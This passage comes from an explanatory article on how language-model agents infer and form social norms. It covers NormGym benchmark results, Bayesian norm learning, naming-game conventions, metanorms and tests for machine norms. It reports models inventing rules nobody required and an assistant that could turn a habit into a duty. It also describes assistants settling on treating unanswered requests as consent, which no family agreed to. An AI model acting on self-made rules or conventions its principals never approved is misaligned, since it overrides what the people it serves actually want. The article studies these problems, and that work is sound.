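| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Humans, best run for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

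GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high when given the norm, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm rather than following it. The human figure only shows that people can solve the tasks. It covers 25 of the norms and counts the best performance on each, so an average person would probably score lower. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so 55.3% may no longer be the best score.

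The models' beliefs improved most in the first 50 steps and hardly at all afterward, although the models kept breaking the norm. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent punished, and almost never after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this rule, and none received a red X. The model abandoned this inference only when it received a red X itself.

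A Bayesian learner would have dropped the theory much sooner. NormGym sanctions every violation, so a single unpunished move that the theory forbids disproves it. Even if the community punished only 5% of violations, the probability of 173 in a row going unpunished would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about one in 7,000.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. They mention the newcomer's own sanctions in words, whereas another agent's sanction appears as a mark in the picture. The memory also records whether the newcomer received a sanction at each of the last ten steps. Reporting every agent's sanctions in the same way would show how much of the weakness lies in the models. The findings about beliefs also depend on grades by GPT-5.6 Sol. Human raters agreed with about 70% of those grades in a sample of 300.

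Like the learner in the orchard, the best model, Claude Opus 5, inferred too many rules, and 43% of the separate rules in its final beliefs had no basis in the norm. For example, it could describe the shape of a queue correctly but add a route to the exit that nobody required. Copying others does not seem to be the main problem. When the researchers gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms it had previously mastered.

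Training helped only a little. The best version of a small Qwen model trained on 33 of the norms succeeded in 13.7% of episodes with the other 17, up from zero, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### When the rule changes after the agent has learned it

In NormGym, each norm stays fixed for the whole episode, and sanctions are immediate and visible to everyone. In a real family, by contrast, a newcomer who breaks a rule may get only a frown a day later, and the rule may have changed since.

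Plain Bayesian updating adapts slowly to such changes. Suppose the newcomer in the cafeteria considers only two possibilities, a rule for everyone and no rule, and starts with even odds. It sees 20 diners return their trays, and each one multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The cafeteria then hires someone to collect the trays and drops the rule. Each diner who now leaves a tray without a rebuke multiplies the odds by (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.8 × 0.98), or about 0.077. The newcomer must see 12 such diners before it considers no rule more likely, and it would need to see more if the rule had lasted longer.

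A simple remedy is to assume that the rule may change at any time. If the newcomer allows a 2% chance of a change before each observation, it never becomes certain of the rule, and seeing two diners who don't follow it lowers its confidence to about 18%. But two diners who simply forgot would have the same effect while the rule is still in force. A designer therefore has to estimate how often norms change, and that rate is likely to differ between a cafeteria and a family with teenagers.

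### The purpose behind a rule

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who study ethics in human-robot interaction, object that behaviour alone may not reveal a norm's purpose. Perhaps nobody phones the grandfather between two and three because he naps, or perhaps because his sister always rings him then. Both explanations predict the observed behaviour equally well, so a Bayesian agent's beliefs about which is right don't change, however many afternoons it observes.

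The rule's purpose matters when circumstances change. If the rule exists because he naps, a silent text message would do no harm. If it exists because his sister calls then, it serves no purpose once she moves her call to the evening. An agent could wait for an afternoon when the two explanations predict different things, such as when his sister is travelling, but such afternoons are rare, and asking takes only one question. Olson proposes a mathematical theory for learning a population's norms from what its members say, allowing for ambiguous statements and unreliable speakers.

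Software that learns norms from behaviour can also turn a habit into a duty. If Ellen has taken every call from Mary's school, an assistant might infer that it must send them to her. Peter then never gets one, and each call Ellen answers looks like further evidence for the rule.

### How a group settles on a convention

Some norms mainly serve to get everyone to do the same thing. For example, drivers can keep to the left or the right, as long as they all choose the same side. Groups can reach such conventions without a vote or a supervising program that writes the rules.

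*The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies* (Vouros, 2015) describes agents that have to schedule joint tasks although they use different names for the same periods and prefer different periods. Each agent interacts only with its neighbours, telling them its choices and learning from the results. A local agreement becomes a norm when every pair of agents in the society with the same two roles makes the same choice.

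Three agents in the orchard also developed shared norms without having any to start with. Each tried out rules that it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence. Many of the resulting rules were useless, but even a useless rule can help a group. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports that an arbitrary taboo led to better outcomes in the middle stages of learning, possibly because it gives agents more practice at complying and punishing.

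Ashery and colleagues (2025) had language models play a naming game, which Anagnou and Salge (2026) analyse in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. In each round, two of 24 agents meet at random and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of only its last five rounds and no information that it belongs to a larger group. The groups nevertheless settled on a single name as their convention. Different runs could end with different names, but some names won much more often, even though the individual agents had shown no such preference.

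The strength of this collective bias depends on group size. In a follow-up that Anagnou and Salge also describe, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened individual agents' existing preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there had been none. Small groups could settle on either word, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. To study such large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the language models with simulated agents that chose words with the same probabilities.

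A committed minority, whose members never change their choice, can overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues found that minorities can shift the norms of language-model groups too, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. A much simpler agent shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone in a large group uses name A, and that each flexible agent uses whichever of two names most of its last five partners used. A committed minority now starts using B:

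- If the minority is 10% of the group, a flexible agent rarely meets B three times in five rounds. The share of agents using B settles at about 11%.
- If it is 25%, about a tenth of the flexible agents switch at first. B's share rises to 33%, which makes more of them switch, and then to 40%, 49% and 61%, until everyone uses it.

The tipping point for these agents is between 16% and 17%. A longer memory or a preference for one of the names would change it, so a threshold measured for one model may not hold for another.

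### Punishing those who don't punish

The naming game rewards agreement automatically. Other norms, such as a ban on cheating, last only if someone is willing to punish violations, which usually leaves the punisher worse off. In the 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a possible solution, the metanorm, which requires people to punish anyone who fails to punish a violation.

Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) repeated Axelrod's simulations with language models and found that metanorms could evolve among them too. But when the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and very vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly everyone cheating. In those runs, agents punished those who had punished cheats, apparently because they saw such punishment as disturbing order. Whether a readiness to punish helps to maintain a norm can therefore depend on what the group regards as an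 offence.

In both experiments the researchers supplied the points and told the agents what to aim for, or let successful strategies spread. Anagnou and Salge argue that the outcomes follow largely from those payoffs. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms when something is at stake, but give little idea of what the models would treat as important without a score. An assistant told to "get a good deal" while staying polite to the supplier's assistant has no score for either goal.

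### Does a regularity among language models count as a norm?

Many definitions of a norm assume human abilities, such as shared intentions or beliefs about what others believe. Anagnou and Salge want a definition that applies to any kind of agent, so they look only at behaviour and propose three tests:

| Test | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the agents' choices become more alike? | There is no regularity to explain |
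| Does the regularity disappear when agents can no longer affect what matters to one another? | The environment or earlier training may produce it |
| Do repeated runs under similar conditions end in different regularities? | The structure of the interaction forces the outcome |

The second test has an exception for norms that a group once enforced and now follows from habit. In a dry landscape, all animals may drink at the same pool simply because there is no other. Stock traders who compete for speed fail the third test because every such market develops the same race towards the fastest possible connection, even though each trader cares how fast the others are. Sharecropping in India passes because nearly everyone within a village divides the harvest in the same proportions, while the proportions differ between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

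Anagnou and Salge apply the same criteria to language models. Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed models a list of participants who all gave the same wrong answer, and the models often abandoned a correct answer to agree with them. This conformity isn't a norm by those criteria, because the other participants were only lines of text and could not react. The models reproduced a human tendency from their training data. The convention in the naming game does qualify as a norm, though weakly because of the collective bias. It no longer qualifies in the very large groups of the follow-up, where one word always wins.

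This conclusion about the naming game depends on treating lost points as enforcement. When an agent picks the wrong name, its partner also loses 50 points, and nobody disapproves or responds. Researchers who separate social norms from conventions by whether people expect sanctions would call the result a convention. It also lacks the "must" in the definition that applies to Mary's curfew, because an agent that picks another name has guessed badly but hasn't broken a rule. Anagnou and Salge's tests are more useful for finding out what keeps a regularity in place than for deciding whether it is a norm or a convention.

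How to change a regularity in agents' behavior depends on whether they could equally well have settled on a different one. Suppose many families' assistants, arranging visits with one another, come to treat an unanswered request as a yes, though none of the families agreed to this. If the assistants could just as easily have settled on the opposite, a committed minority that always waits for an answer might get the rest to switch. If the models' training forces the outcome, starting over would produce the same convention. Instructing every assistant to begin with the other convention might still work, because Flint and colleagues found that in some cases it was also stable, although no group reached it without help.
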